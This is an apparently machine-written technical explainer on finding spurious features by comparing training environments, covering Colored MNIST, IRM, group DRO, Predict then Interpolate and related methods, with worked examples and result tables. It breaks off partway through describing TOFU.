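# Recovering spurious features from differences between training environments and using them on new targets

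## What environments are and why one dataset is not enough

A classifier is a program that assigns labels to inputs, such as the name of an animal to a photograph. It learns from labelled examples, picking up any property of the input, or feature, that helps predict the label. Some of these, called spurious features, have little to do with what the label names. They predict well in the training data because of how the data happened to be collected, and they stop predicting well when the place, time or population changes. One way to find them is to compare data from several sources and look for relationships that differ between the sources.

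The usual illustration, used in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), is an imagined collection of photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels stand in deserts. A neural network trained on the collection does well on it but fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach, because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. Ordinary training does nothing to discourage this, since the landscape does predict the animal in the collection.

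Now suppose the photographs come from two countries. In the first, 80% of the cows stand on grass, and in the second, 90% do. Cows have the same shape in both. Grass is strongly linked to the label "cow" in each country, but the strength of the link differs, which suggests that grass is not part of what makes an animal a cow.

### Environments, stable features and unstable features

Each country in the example is an environment, meaning a part of the data collected under one set of circumstances, such as a place, a time or a subgroup. Each environment $e$ has its own joint distribution $P^e(X, Y)$ of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$, but the task is the same in all of them. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from text classification, where one environment might hold formal book reviews and another informal tweets.

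The definition that fits best here comes from *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023). A feature $X_S$ is stable if $P(Y \mid X_S)$ does not depend on the environment $E$, meaning that once the feature is known, the environment adds no information about the label $Y$. A feature $X_U$ is unstable if $P(Y \mid X_U)$ does depend on $E$. In the photographs, if there are equal numbers of cows and camels, and 20% of the camels stand on grass in the first country and 10% in the second, then the probability that an animal on grass is a cow is 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second, so grass is unstable.

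Stability in this sense depends on which environments someone has collected. If cows had appeared on grass 80% of the time in both countries, grass would have seemed stable. Bao, Chang and Barzilay (2021), in *Predict then Interpolate*, point out that the distinction between stable and unstable features is undefined when the training environments all share one distribution. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove for a linear model with Gaussian data that without variation between environments, the stable part of the input can be impossible to identify even from unlimited data.

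An unstable feature can still be informative. Grass is good evidence for a cow in both countries, but how much weight it deserves changes from place to place, so a classifier that fixes the weight in advance may get it badly wrong somewhere new.

Stable features are often causes of the label, and unstable ones are often its effects. In a small regression example from Arjovsky and colleagues, a variable $X_1$ causes $Y$ with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$ with noise of variance 1. The environments differ in $\sigma^2$, which is also the variance of $X_1$. A regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives the coefficient 1 in every environment. A regression on both variables gives $X_2$ the coefficient $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is 0.91 when $\sigma^2$ is 10 and 0.95 when it is 20. (Only the average of $Y$ given $X_1$ is stable here, since the spread around it changes with $\sigma^2$.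 For two-valued labels, the average determines the whole distribution, so a stable average means a stable distribution.) However, Krueger and colleagues (2020) note in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* that a predictor can be stable across environments while using relationships that are not causal.

Common practice discards the environment information. MNIST, a popular set of handwritten digit images, was built from an older collection in which different writers produced digits under different conditions. Its makers shuffled the writers so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes. This allows a fair test of ordinary learning but, as Arjovsky and colleagues observe, it destroys the record of what stayed the same from writer to writer.

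### Why one environment cannot settle the question

An algorithm can't tell which feature is spurious from inputs and labels alone, however clever it is. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (Bao, Chang and Barzilay, 2022) illustrates this with images of digits, coloured so that colour and shape tend to go together. Colour is the bias to remove if the task is to name the digit, but shape is the bias if the task is to name the colour. The images are the same in both tasks, and the labels mostly line up because colour and shape are correlated. An algorithm that discards colour in the first task will therefore also discard it in the second, where colour is what it should predict.

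*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives a numerical example of this symmetry. Shape, colour and label each take two values, and two environments each contribute half of the data. In world A, shape is the stable feature and agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments, while colour agrees 80% of the time in environment 1 and 90% in environment 2. In world B, colour is the stable feature and agrees with the label 85% of the time in both environments, while shape agrees 80% of the time in environment 1 and 70% in environment 2. Multiplying the rates gives the share of examples with each combination of shape, colour and label.

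| What agrees with the label | A, env. 1 | A, env. 2 | B, env. 1 | B, env. 2 | Pooled, A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 60% | 67.5% | 68% | 59.5% | 63.75% |
| Shape only | 15% | 7.5% | 12% | 10.5% | 11.25% |
| Colour only | 20% | 22.5% | 17% | 25.5% | 21.25% |
| Neither | 5% | 2.5% | 3% | 4.5% | 3.75% |

An algorithm without environment records has only the last column to work with, and that column is the same in both worlds. More data would only make the estimate of that column more precise. The worlds are easy to tell apart when the environments are kept separate. In A, the total for shape (the first two rows) is 75% in both environments, while the total for colour changes. In B, the total for colour stays the same and the total for shape changes.

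The problem in this example is general. Lin and colleagues prove that for any data-generating process of the type they consider, another process yields the same joint distribution of inputs and labels but has different stable features. Any method that uses only input-label pairs therefore needs an additional assumption to identify the stable features. A common assumption is that spurious features are easier to learn than stable ones. This is often true, and methods that rely on it do well when it is, but the data cannot confirm it.

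### Colored MNIST and ordinary training

World A is, in its essentials, a real benchmark. Arjovsky and colleagues built it from MNIST under the name Colored MNIST, and much of the later work on unstable features uses it or some variant. The recipe has three steps:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25 to get the final label. Shape now agrees with the label only 75% of the time, in every environment.
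3. Colour the digit red or green so that the colour agrees with the final label 80% of the time in the first training environment, 90% in the second, and 10% in the test environment.

Without the label noise in step 2, shape would predict the label perfectly and a classifier would have little use for colour. The noise makes colour the better predictor in training, with 85% accuracy over the two environments together, so a method that only maximises training accuracy will rely on colour. The reversal in step 3 then makes this reliance easy to see in the test score. A classifier that uses only colour gets 10%, compared with 75% for one that uses only shape.

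Ordinary training is a method of exactly this kind. Its technical name is empirical risk minimization (ERM), and it picks the classifier $f$ with the smallest average loss $\ell$ over the pooled set $D$ of all $n$ training examples, whichever environment they come from:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell(f(x), y)$$

On Colored MNIST, ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments but 17.1% in the test environment, far worse than guessing. The same training on greyscale copies of the images gave 73.0% test accuracy. This shows that ERM could have learned to use shape, but on the coloured images it relied on colour because colour predicted the training labels better.

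Authors have since changed the digits, the noise level and the rates of agreement, so Colored MNIST scores from different papers are seldom comparable.

### Invariant risk minimization

The method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in response is invariant risk minimization (IRM). It divides the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns those features into a prediction. The objective has two levels. On the inner level, $w$ must be the best possible classifier on top of $\Phi$ in each environment separately. On the outer level, among all the pairs that meet this condition, IRM picks the pair with the lowest total loss. With $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$:

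$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every training environment } e$$

Colored MNIST shows why the condition rules out colour. The odds that a red digit has label 1 are about 4 to 1 in the first training environment and about 9 to 1 in the second. If $\Phi$ keeps colour, the best classifier on its output must give colour more weight in the second environment than in the first, so no single $w$ is best in both. The odds that a digit's shape matches its label are 3 to 1 in each environment, so the same classifier on shape is best in both.

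Solving the two-level problem exactly is impractical. The practical version fixes $w$ at the number 1 and adds a penalty that grows when rescaling the model's output would lower the loss in some environment. A weight on the penalty sets the balance between accuracy and invariance. On Colored MNIST, this version scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% at test. A perfect shape classifier would score 75% on both.

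IRM also passes the symmetry test. Lin and colleagues built world B as a second dataset, in which colour is the stable feature and shape's correlation with the label reverses at test. Given the environments, IRM scored 66.4% on Colored MNIST and 84.7% on its mirror image. EIIL, which guesses the environments using an ordinary, biased classifier, scored slightly higher on Colored MNIST, at 67.2%, but only 17.8% on the mirror image, because it discarded colour both times. A good score on Colored MNIST alone is therefore weak evidence that a method can find spurious features without environments, since the method may only have a built-in bias that suits the benchmark.

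Grunenwald and colleagues recently applied the design to text. They planted shortcuts in three datasets, in one case inserting tokens that agree with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. They created the link between shortcut and label in three ways, giving nine settings. When they reversed the link at test, IRM beat ERM in all nine, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data that resembled the training data, IRM lost 2.2 to 11.7 points because it gave up a feature that still works there. Their set-up was controlled, with a frozen language model and a single trainable layer on top, and they acknowledge that IRM's value on naturally occurring shifts remains disputed.

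### Group DRO, and why environments make poor groups

Another approach leaves the notion of invariance aside and protects whichever examples fare worst. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) sorts the training data into groups and minimizes the loss of the group where the model does worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write it as

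$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $P_g$ for the distribution of group $g$. The formula protects against every mixture of the groups as well, because the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses and can't exceed the largest of them.

Their best-known test is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs that they pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. The two labels and two backgrounds make four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. ERM classified 97.3% of the test images correctly on average but only 60.0% in its worst group. This worst-group accuracy has become a standard measure of how much a classifier depends on a spurious feature. Group DRO raised it to 84.6%,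 but only with a strong penalty on large weights. A network that fits every training image perfectly has almost no loss in any group, so group DRO has almost nothing left to reduce.

The catch is that someone must know the spurious feature beforehand and record its value for every training image. Environments usually come free with the data, so it is tempting to use them as the groups. In *Predict then Interpolate*, Bao and colleagues explain why this fails. Mix the two training environments of Colored MNIST in any proportion, with share $q$ from the first and $1-q$ from the second. Colour then agrees with the label at the rate

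$$0.8\,q + 0.9\,(1-q)$$

which always lies between 80% and 90%. Shape stays at 75%. In every mixture colour is the better guide, and protection against all the mixtures gives no reason to drop it. Seen from the side of the worst case, a classifier that follows colour has 80% accuracy in its worse environment, and one that follows shape has 75%. Group DRO ends up with the classifier that best fits the 80% environment. The test environment, where colour agrees 10% of the time, lies outside anything that mixing could produce.

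Experiments support this. On a ten-class version of the coloured digits, Bao and colleagues measured 16.05% test accuracy for group DRO with environments as groups and 15.65% for ERM. An oracle, a comparison model given the value of the unstable feature, reached 70.04%. Krueger and colleagues trained models on Colored MNIST with an increasing penalty on the difference in loss between the two training environments. Eliminating the models' reliance on colour raised their training loss, so the model with the lowest loss in its worse training environment, which is the one group DRO would select, was not the one that generalized best.

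Arjovsky and colleagues give a general result that explains these numbers. Under mild conditions, minimizing the worst loss across environments leads to a solution that also fits some weighted average of the environments. This is in effect ERM with the environments reweighted, and no reweighting will make colour unhelpful when it helps in all of them.

The min-max formula would work if the groups were defined by label and colour together. Equal weight on the four combinations gives a mixture in which colour agrees with the label exactly half the time, while shape still agrees 75% of the time. But forming these groups requires the value of the unstable feature for each example, which is missing.

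### Two routes

One approach, taken by IRM, is to learn the stable features directly and discard the unstable ones without identifying them. Bao and colleagues object that a representation IRM trains on all environments at once could, in the extreme, simply encode the label. It would satisfy the invariance condition perfectly, whatever mixture of stable and unstable features produced it, and its behaviour in a new environment would be unpredictable.

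The alternative, and the subject of this report, is to recover the unstable features first and then decide how to use them. They might supply the groups that group DRO needs. Bao and colleagues form such groups from the mistakes that a classifier trained on one environment makes on another. An unstable feature found in one task can also be useful in another. In their work on transfer, Bao and colleagues suggest that a background that misleads a classifier of cows and camels may well mislead one of sheep and antelopes, and the sheep and antelope data may come from only one environment. Eastwood and colleagues argue for keeping unstable features, because they still carry information, and adjusting their use to each new environment.

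## Sorting examples by the mistakes of a classifier from another environment

Suppose someone trains a classifier on photographs from the country where 90% of the cows stand on grass, then runs it on photographs from the country where only 80% do. The classifier relies heavily on grass, so most of its mistakes will be cows on sand and camels on grass. Among those mistakes, grass is associated with camels instead of cows, and finding the mistakes doesn't require knowing in advance that grass was the problem.

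Bao and colleagues turned this observation into a training method, Predict then Interpolate (PI), which has three stages:

1. For each environment $E_i$, train a classifier $f_i$ on that environment alone, in the ordinary way.
2. For each pair of environments, run $f_i$ on $E_j$ and split $E_j$ into the examples that $f_i$ gets right, $E_j^{i\checkmark}$, and those it gets wrong, $E_j^{i\times}$. This split is a cross-environment partition.
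3. Train the final classifier with group DRO, using all of these sets as the groups.

Two environments give four groups, because each classifier splits the other's environment in two. In general, $n$ environments give $2n(n-1)$ groups. Group DRO protects against every mixture, or interpolation, of these groups, which explains the method's name. For regression, Bao and colleagues suggest splitting on a threshold for the squared error. They also suggest refining the groups by repeating the first two stages on them, but they tested neither idea.

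### A worked example

Bao and colleagues illustrate the method with a binary label whose values are equally common, and two features that usually match it. The stable feature matches the label 80% of the time in both environments. The unstable feature matches it 100% of the time in environment 1 and 90% in environment 2.

Classifier 1 has a perfect predictor in the unstable feature and ignores the stable one. On 1,000 cases from environment 2, it gets 900 right and 100 wrong:

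| What agrees with the label | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both features | 720 | 0 |
| Unstable feature only | 180 | 0 |
| Stable feature only | 0 | 80 |
| Neither | 0 | 20 |

The correlation between the unstable feature and the label is +1 among the examples the classifier gets right and −1 among those it gets wrong. The stable feature agrees with the label 80% of the time in both sets. If each set gets half of the total weight, the unstable feature agrees with the label half the time and so no longer helps predict it, while the stable feature still agrees 80% of the time. Bao and colleagues call such a mixture an oracle distribution.

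Group DRO does not require equal weights for the two sets, but in this example it reaches the same classifier. For each kind of example in the correctly classified set, the misclassified set has the same proportion of examples with the same label and stable feature but the opposite unstable feature. Using the unstable feature to improve predictions on one set therefore worsens them on the other. A classifier that follows the unstable feature scores 100% on one set and 0% on the other, while one that follows the stable feature scores 80% on both. Bao and colleagues prove that the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss across the two sets uses only the stable feature.

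Splitting environment 1 by classifier 2's mistakes adds little. Classifier 2 also follows the unstable feature whenever the two features disagree, because in environment 2 that feature matches the label 90% of the time and the stable feature 80%. In environment 1 the unstable feature always matches the label, so classifier 2 makes no mistakes there. All the useful information comes from classifier 1's 100 mistakes in environment 2.

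### The theory

The general analysis starts from a formula for the two sets, Proposition 1 in the paper. Write $x_1$ for the stable feature and $x_2$ for the unstable one, and suppose that $f_i$ has learned the true probabilities $P_i(y \mid x_1, x_2)$ of its own environment. Let $p$ be the probability that $f_i$ assigns to an example's true label. Each example in environment $j$ then counts towards the right answers with weight $p$ and towards the mistakes with weight $1-p$, which divides the environment's distribution $P_j$ into two parts:

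$$\alpha_j^i\,P_j^{i\checkmark} = p\,P_j, \qquad (1-\alpha_j^i)\,P_j^{i\times} = (1-p)\,P_j$$

Here $P_j^{i\checkmark}$ is the distribution of the right answers and $P_j^{i\times}$ is that of the mistakes. The number $\alpha_j^i$ is the average of $p$ over environment $j$.

Theorem 1 concerns the sign of the unstable correlation among the mistakes. It has three assumptions:

- The two features are independent of each other once the label is known.
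- The two labels are equally common in every distribution involved, including the sets of right and wrong answers.
- Each value of the unstable feature is equally common overall in the two environments.

Under these assumptions, if the covariance between the unstable feature and the label is larger in environment $i$ than in environment $j$, it is negative among the mistakes of $f_i$ on $E_j$ and positive among the mistakes of $f_j$ on $E_i$. Because these covariances have opposite signs, some mixture of the groups must have zero covariance. This holds whether the original correlations were positive or negative.

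Bao and colleagues concede that independence given the label may be too restrictive in practice. Without it, and without the matched frequencies, they have only an upper bound:

$$(1-\alpha_j^i)\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_2,Y;P_j^{i\times}) \;<\; \alpha_i^i\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_2,Y;P_i^{i\checkmark}) - \alpha_j^i\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_2,Y;P_j^{i\checkmark})$$

Here $P_i^{i\checkmark}$ describes the examples that $f_i$ classifies correctly in its own environment. The published inequality has these weights inverted because of an error in the last step of the proof; the form above follows from the definitions. The right-hand side can be positive, so the correlation among the mistakes need not reverse. The bound is very weak, because with balanced labels it is just a rearrangement of the premise that the covariance is larger in environment $i$.

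Even where Theorem 1 applies, the trained classifier may still use the unstable feature. Group DRO minimizes the worst-case loss over a set of mixtures that includes the oracle distribution, so this loss is an upper bound on the loss under the oracle distribution. But the worst mixture may be a different one, in which the unstable feature is still useful. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that in this case their method does not guarantee that the final classifier ignores the unstable feature.

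The method has two degenerate cases. If $\alpha_j^i = 0$, every prediction is wrong, which happens when the unstable feature always matches the label in one environment and never does in the other. Mixing the two environments directly then gives the oracle distribution. If $\alpha_j^i = 1$, every prediction is right, and Bao and colleagues take this to mean that $f_i$ already ignores the unstable feature. This inference can fail when each prediction is simply right or wrong. In the worked example, classifier 2 relies entirely on the unstable feature but still gets every case in environment 1 right.

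### When the stable feature is the stronger one

Proposition 1 splits each example's weight between the two sets according to the predicted probabilities, whereas the algorithm puts the whole example in one set, depending on whether the most probable label is correct. This difference has no effect in the worked example, because classifier 1 is always certain, but it matters when the classifier is unsure.

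The paper does not consider the case where the stable feature predicts the label better than the unstable one. The following figures for such a case are newly calculated from the paper's definitions and are not published results. The stable feature agrees with the label 95% of the time in both environments, and the unstable feature agrees 90% of the time in environment 1 and 80% in environment 2. Labels are balanced and the features are independent given the label, so all the assumptions of Theorem 1 hold.

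When the features disagree, classifier 1 follows the stable one, since odds of 19 to 1 beat odds of 9 to 1. Applied to 1,000 cases from environment 2, it gives these two versions of the mistakes:

| What agrees with the label | Cases | Hard mistakes | Probability-weighted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 760 | 0 | 4.42 |
| Stable feature only | 190 | 0 | 61.07 |
| Unstable feature only | 40 | 40 | 27.14 |
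| Neither | 10 | 10 | 9.94 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 102.57 |

In all 50 hard mistakes, the stable feature disagrees with the label. The unstable feature agrees with the label in 40 of them, or 80%, the same rate as among the 950 right answers. This is the worked example with the two features swapped. Splitting in the other direction doesn't help, because classifier 2 also follows the stable feature and makes 50 mistakes per 1,000. Across the four groups, a classifier that follows the unstable feature is always at least 80% accurate, while one that follows the stable feature scores 0% in two of them, so group DRO now learns to discard the stable feature.

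In a new environment where the unstable feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time, PI's classifier would score 10%, while ERM's would rely on the stable feature and score 95%.

With probability weighting, the unstable feature agrees with the label on about 31% of the mistakes by weight, and the stable feature on about 64%. Only the unstable correlation has reversed. This matches Theorem 1, but the theorem covers a procedure that the algorithm does not carry out.

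#### Why the weighted version gets the sign right

There is a short explanation for the 31%. From Proposition 1, the odds of a label given both features, among the weighted mistakes, are

$$\frac{P_j^{i\times}(1 \mid x_1,x_2)}{P_j^{i\times}(0 \mid x_1,x_2)} = \frac{P_j(1 \mid x_1,x_2)}{P_j(0 \mid x_1,x_2)} \bigg/ \frac{P_i(1 \mid x_1,x_2)}{P_i(0 \mid x_1,x_2)}$$

or the odds in environment $j$ divided by the odds in environment $i$. The stable feature multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels. The unstable feature contributes odds of 4 to 1 in environment 2 and 9 to 1 in environment 1, which leaves 4 to 9. It therefore agrees with the label in 4/13 of the weight, or 31%.

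The cancellation removes the contribution of any feature whose link to the label hasn't changed, so the weighted mistakes are good for detecting an unstable feature but make poor training groups. In these sets, the stable feature adds no information about the label once the unstable one is known. Its 64% agreement with the label arises only because the two features usually disagree there. Among the weighted mistakes of classifier 2 on environment 1, the unstable feature agrees with the label 69% of the time and the stable one only 40%. No classifier can be right more than about 51% of the time in both sets of mistakes, so group DRO could learn almost nothing by minimizing its worst-group loss.

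The weighted version would be easy to try. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) criticizes group DRO for forcing each example into a single group, with no room for uncertainty, and uses probabilities of membership instead. But by the calculation above, using Proposition 1's weights this way would fix the sign of the unstable correlation without making PI work. EIIL, the environment-guessing method from the previous section, has a similar rounding step. According to *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024), it first learns a soft assignment of examples to its two environments and then converts it to a hard one.

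#### What the second environment contributes

In both numerical examples, classifiers 1 and 2 give the same answer for every case, so splitting environment 2 with its own classifier would have produced the same sets. The hard partition depends on which feature the classifier follows, not on the difference between the environments, which is supposed to reveal the unstable feature.

This matters for Lin and colleagues' mirrored version of Colored MNIST, where colour is both the stable feature and the stronger one. Ideal classifiers from both environments would rely on colour. PI would then group the examples by whether colour matches the label and discard colour, even though its environment records distinguish this dataset from the original. IRM did well on the mirrored version with the same records.

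The second environment does seem to help real networks, which don't learn exact probabilities. Bao and colleagues planted a token in two sets of beer reviews and varied how often it agreed with the label in each set, between 80% and 89% of the time. PI generalized better when the two rates were further apart.

### The experiments

In the published experiments on planted features, the unstable feature was more useful to the networks, so these experiments cover the favourable case. Bao and colleagues used two datasets of this kind.

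The digit dataset extends Colored MNIST to ten classes and ten colours, with the same rates of agreement between colour and label. Environment 1 is the one with 90% agreement, and each training environment has 14,995 images. For the beer reviews, the task is to classify the sentiment towards one aspect of the beer (look, aroma or palate). A planted token agrees with the sentiment as often as colour agrees with the label in the digits, but the reviews have no added label noise.

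They also tested the method on two datasets whose environments were defined by a recorded attribute. The biases of interest involved other attributes, which the method was not told about. ASK2ME contains abstracts of medical papers, and the task is to decide whether an abstract is informative about cancer risk for people who carry a gene mutation. One environment contains the abstracts that mention breast cancer, and the other contains the rest. CelebA contains photographs of faces, the task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the environments are women and men. The score for both datasets is the worst-group accuracy for each attribute, such as another disease or a hat, averaged over all the attributes.

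| Test | ERM | Group DRO | IRM | PI | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-class digits | 15.65 | 16.05 | 12.89 | 71.56 | 70.04 |
| Beer, look | 60.96 | 62.75 | 63.31 | 70.66 | 73.51 |
| Beer, aroma | 51.99 | 53.39 | 53.25 | 67.35 | 69.99 |
| Beer, palate | 46.69 | 46.35 | 44.09 | 61.51 | 66.33 |
| ASK2ME | 59.04 | 67.34 | 57.85 | 74.14 | – |
| CelebA | 60.06 | 84.25 | 78.51 | 87.04 | – |

The groups in the group DRO column are combinations of environment and label. For the digits and the reviews, every method's settings were chosen on validation data from the training environments, which is realistic but difficult for IRM (a later section discusses this choice). PI's small lead over the oracle on the digits means little, because in another set of runs in the same paper PI scored 69.68% and the oracle 71.60%.

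PI's large lead over IRM and group DRO on the digits is convincing for the situation tested. PI scored 71.16% on validation data that resembled the training data and 71.56% in the test environment, so its accuracy barely changed when the colours were reassigned, while ERM's fell from 81.21% to 15.65%. PI's computing time was also modest, at about 12 minutes, compared with 17 for group DRO and 3 for ERM.

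#### Did the partitions reverse the correlation?

Bao and colleagues measured the unstable correlation among the mistakes of classifier 1 on environment 2. For the reviews it was −0.80 for look, −0.93 for aroma and −0.92 for palate, compared with +0.60 in the whole of environment 2. For the digits it was −0.10, which is close to the limit for ten colours. If the colour never matches the label and is otherwise random, the correlation is −1/9, or about −0.11.

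In the review experiment, the token was "stronger" than the language in the sense that the small text network could use it more easily, so the mistakes exposed the token. The review labels have no added noise, so the text could in principle predict sentiment better than a token that is right 80% or 90% of the time, but even the oracle classified only 66% to 74% of the test reviews correctly.

A correlation of −0.80 also means that the sorting was imperfect. If labels and tokens are balanced, the token agrees with the label in about one mistake in ten. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (2021) explains why such mixing can be harmful. Group DRO raises the weight of a whole group, so if a group contains both examples that break the spurious correlation and examples that follow it, training emphasizes both. The model may then still rely on part of the correlation.

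#### The recorded attributes

The gains on ASK2ME and CelebA are smaller and harder to interpret. On ASK2ME, PI improved the average worst-group accuracy by 6.8 points over group DRO, but not for every disease. The two methods tied at 50% for kidney cancer, and group DRO did better for polyp syndrome (77.29% against 69.23%). Some of the groups must be very small. ERM's worst-group accuracy for kidney cancer was 16.67%, or one in six, and in a group of six abstracts, one answer changes the score by 17 points.

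On CelebA, one of the two partitions split the women by hair colour rather than by a hidden attribute. About 24% of the women in the data are blond but only 2% of the men, which clearly violates the assumption that labels are equally common. As a result, the classifier trained on men labelled every woman dark-haired, so its mistakes were the blond women and its correct predictions were the dark-haired women. These are two of the groups already used in group DRO.

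PI's 2.8-point advantage on CelebA must therefore come from the other partition, which splits the men by whether the classifier trained on women classified them correctly. The partitions had opposite correlations for 22 of the 38 remaining attributes on CelebA and for 13 of 15 on ASK2ME. A classifier's mistakes across environments defined by one recorded attribute can thus expose biases in other attributes, though on CelebA they did so for little more than half.

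### Tests with a stronger or simpler stable feature

*Predict then Interpolate* has no experiment in which networks prefer the stable feature. Experiments with related methods cover this case, and those methods fail much as the calculation above predicts.

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), which introduced EIIL, varied the label noise in Colored MNIST. With more than 20% noise, colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, and EIIL matched or beat IRM without being given the environments. With 10% to 20% noise, it was worse than IRM but better than ERM. With less than 10%, shape predicts better, so the reference classifier learns shape, and EIIL failed while ERM did well. Like PI, EIIL depends on a classifier that has learned the wrong feature, though it does not split examples by mistakes across environments.

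More informative is a comparison by Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, because it separates how well a feature predicts from how easy it is to learn. Their method, XRM, trains two networks on random halves of a single dataset. It gradually replaces labels with the networks' own confident mistakes on held-out examples, which pushes the networks further towards whatever they already rely on, and then groups examples by whether either network gets them wrong. They ran it, followed by group DRO, on four versions of Colored MNIST:

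| Stable feature | Unstable feature in training | ERM | XRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, 75% | Colour, 80% and 90% | 37% | 71% |
| Shape, 85% | Colour, 70% and 80% | 67% | 82% |
| Colour, 75% | Shape, 80% and 90% | 75% | 40% |
| Colour, 85% | Shape, 80% and 70% | 85% | 57% |

XRM did well whenever shape was stable, even at 85%, where shape is the better predictor, and badly whenever colour was stable, even at 75%, where colour is the worse predictor. Networks learn colour faster than shape, and for XRM this mattered more than which feature was the better predictor.

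These results complicate the calculation for PI, which assumes classifiers that have learned the exact probabilities. A real network may follow an easy unstable feature even when a harder stable one predicts better, and PI could then succeed where it would fail with an ideal classifier. It could also fail where the stable feature is weaker but easier. XRM's relabelling exaggerates a network's preferences, and PI has no such step, so the exact scores don't apply to PI. But PI still depends on which feature the splitting classifier follows. Before the third stage, a practitioner with environment records could check this by looking at whether the mistakes have anything in common that plainly ought to predict the label.

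*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) also splits examples by a classifier's mistakes, but applies this to graphs, such as molecules. It trains an assistant model and sorts graphs by whether the assistant's predictions are right. In its example, the task is to tell graphs that contain a house-shaped part from graphs that contain a cycle. Houses usually come with a grid and cycles with a hexagon, so the assistant learns to rely on grids and hexagons. Instead of using group DRO, the paper's method, GALA, looks for the part that graphs with the same label share across the right and wrong sets. GALA improved accuracy by up to 30% on some datasets.

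Chen and colleagues say this works only if the spurious part varies between the underlying environments and the stable and spurious parts are not equally strong predictors. In their example, the stable part disagrees with the label 20% of the time, and the spurious part disagrees 10% of the time in one environment and 30% in the other. Both disagree 20% of the time in the pooled data, so they can't be told apart. The assistant must also be sensitive to shifts between environments, meaning it must rely on the spurious part. They admit that in practice it is usually unknown which correlation is stronger.

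### Recent uses of mistakes

Methods from 2026 still use difficult or misclassified examples, but often take them from one dataset and train differently afterwards. *HSFM* (2026) freezes the feature extractor of an ERM model, on the view that ERM features usually contain the needed information and that the errors come from the decision rule applied to them. It adapts the final layer on one set of examples, guided by the loss on a separate set of hard examples.

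*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) compares its method with two older ones that are similar to PI, JTT and GIC. JTT trains an ERM model, then trains a second model on the training data with the first model's misclassified examples repeated. GIC contrasts the training data with a comparison dataset that has a different mix of groups, trains a classifier to predict the spurious attribute, and passes the inferred groups to a method such as group DRO. GIC is closer to PI than JTT is, because it also uses a difference between two datasets.

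Combined with label noise, this case is hard for any method that relies on a classifier's mistakes. In the 95% example above, if the stable feature disagrees with the label only when the label is wrong, then the 50 hard mistakes are exactly the mislabelled examples, and PI would treat them as a group to protect.

Group DRO can leave many minority examples misclassified even when the groups are right. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) ran group DRO with group labels from SpRAy, an automatic method that does not use mistakes. In one version of an artificial dataset called Squares, group DRO reduced the share of minority examples misclassified from nearly all to about half, while accuracy in the majority groups fell. SpRAy's labels for Squares were almost perfectly accurate, so better partitions would not have helped much there.

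PI uses its partitions only to train a classifier for the same task. In their later work on transfer, Bao and colleagues use the partitions to measure how similar the unstable features of different examples are. They prove that, under the assumptions of the earlier theory and in large enough batches, examples with the same label have more similar unstable features on average when $f_i$ classifies all of them correctly than when it classifies only some of them correctly. This makes it possible to learn a representation of the unstable feature.

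## Learning a representation of the unstable feature

A cross-environment partition applies only to the task that produced it. A classifier trained to tell cows from camels will label a photograph of a sheep "cow" or "camel". Both labels are wrong, so sorting photographs of sheep and antelopes by whether the classifier labels them correctly would put them all in the same set.

What the photographs in each source set have in common doesn't directly reveal the background either, because both backgrounds appear in both sets. If the classifier relies on grass to recognize cows, it gets cows on grass and camels on sand right, and cows on sand and camels on grass wrong. The sets differ in whether the background fits the label, and the label means nothing in the new task. Among the cows alone, however, the sets differ in background, because the correctly classified cows are on grass and the misclassified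 ones are on sand.

Bao and colleagues designed TOFU, short for "Transfer OF Unstable features", for a target task that has only one environment but is related to a source task that has several. The first half of the method uses the source task to learn a function that maps any input, without its label, to numbers describing its unstable feature. Bao's 2022 doctoral thesis, *Efficient and Robust Algorithms for Practical Machine Learning*, places the method between PI, which needs several environments for the task itself, and a later algorithm that looks for biases using only input-label pairs.

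### Steps S.1 to S.3

The source half has three steps, the first two of which come from PI. S.1 trains a classifier $f_i$ on each source environment $E_i$, and S.2 splits every other source environment $E_j$ into the examples that $f_i$ gets right and those it gets wrong. PI then trains its final classifier on these sets, whereas TOFU uses them in S.3 to train a neural network $f_Z$ that maps an input to a vector. Among examples with the same label, those that $f_i$ gets right should have vectors close to each other and far from the vectors of those it gets wrong.

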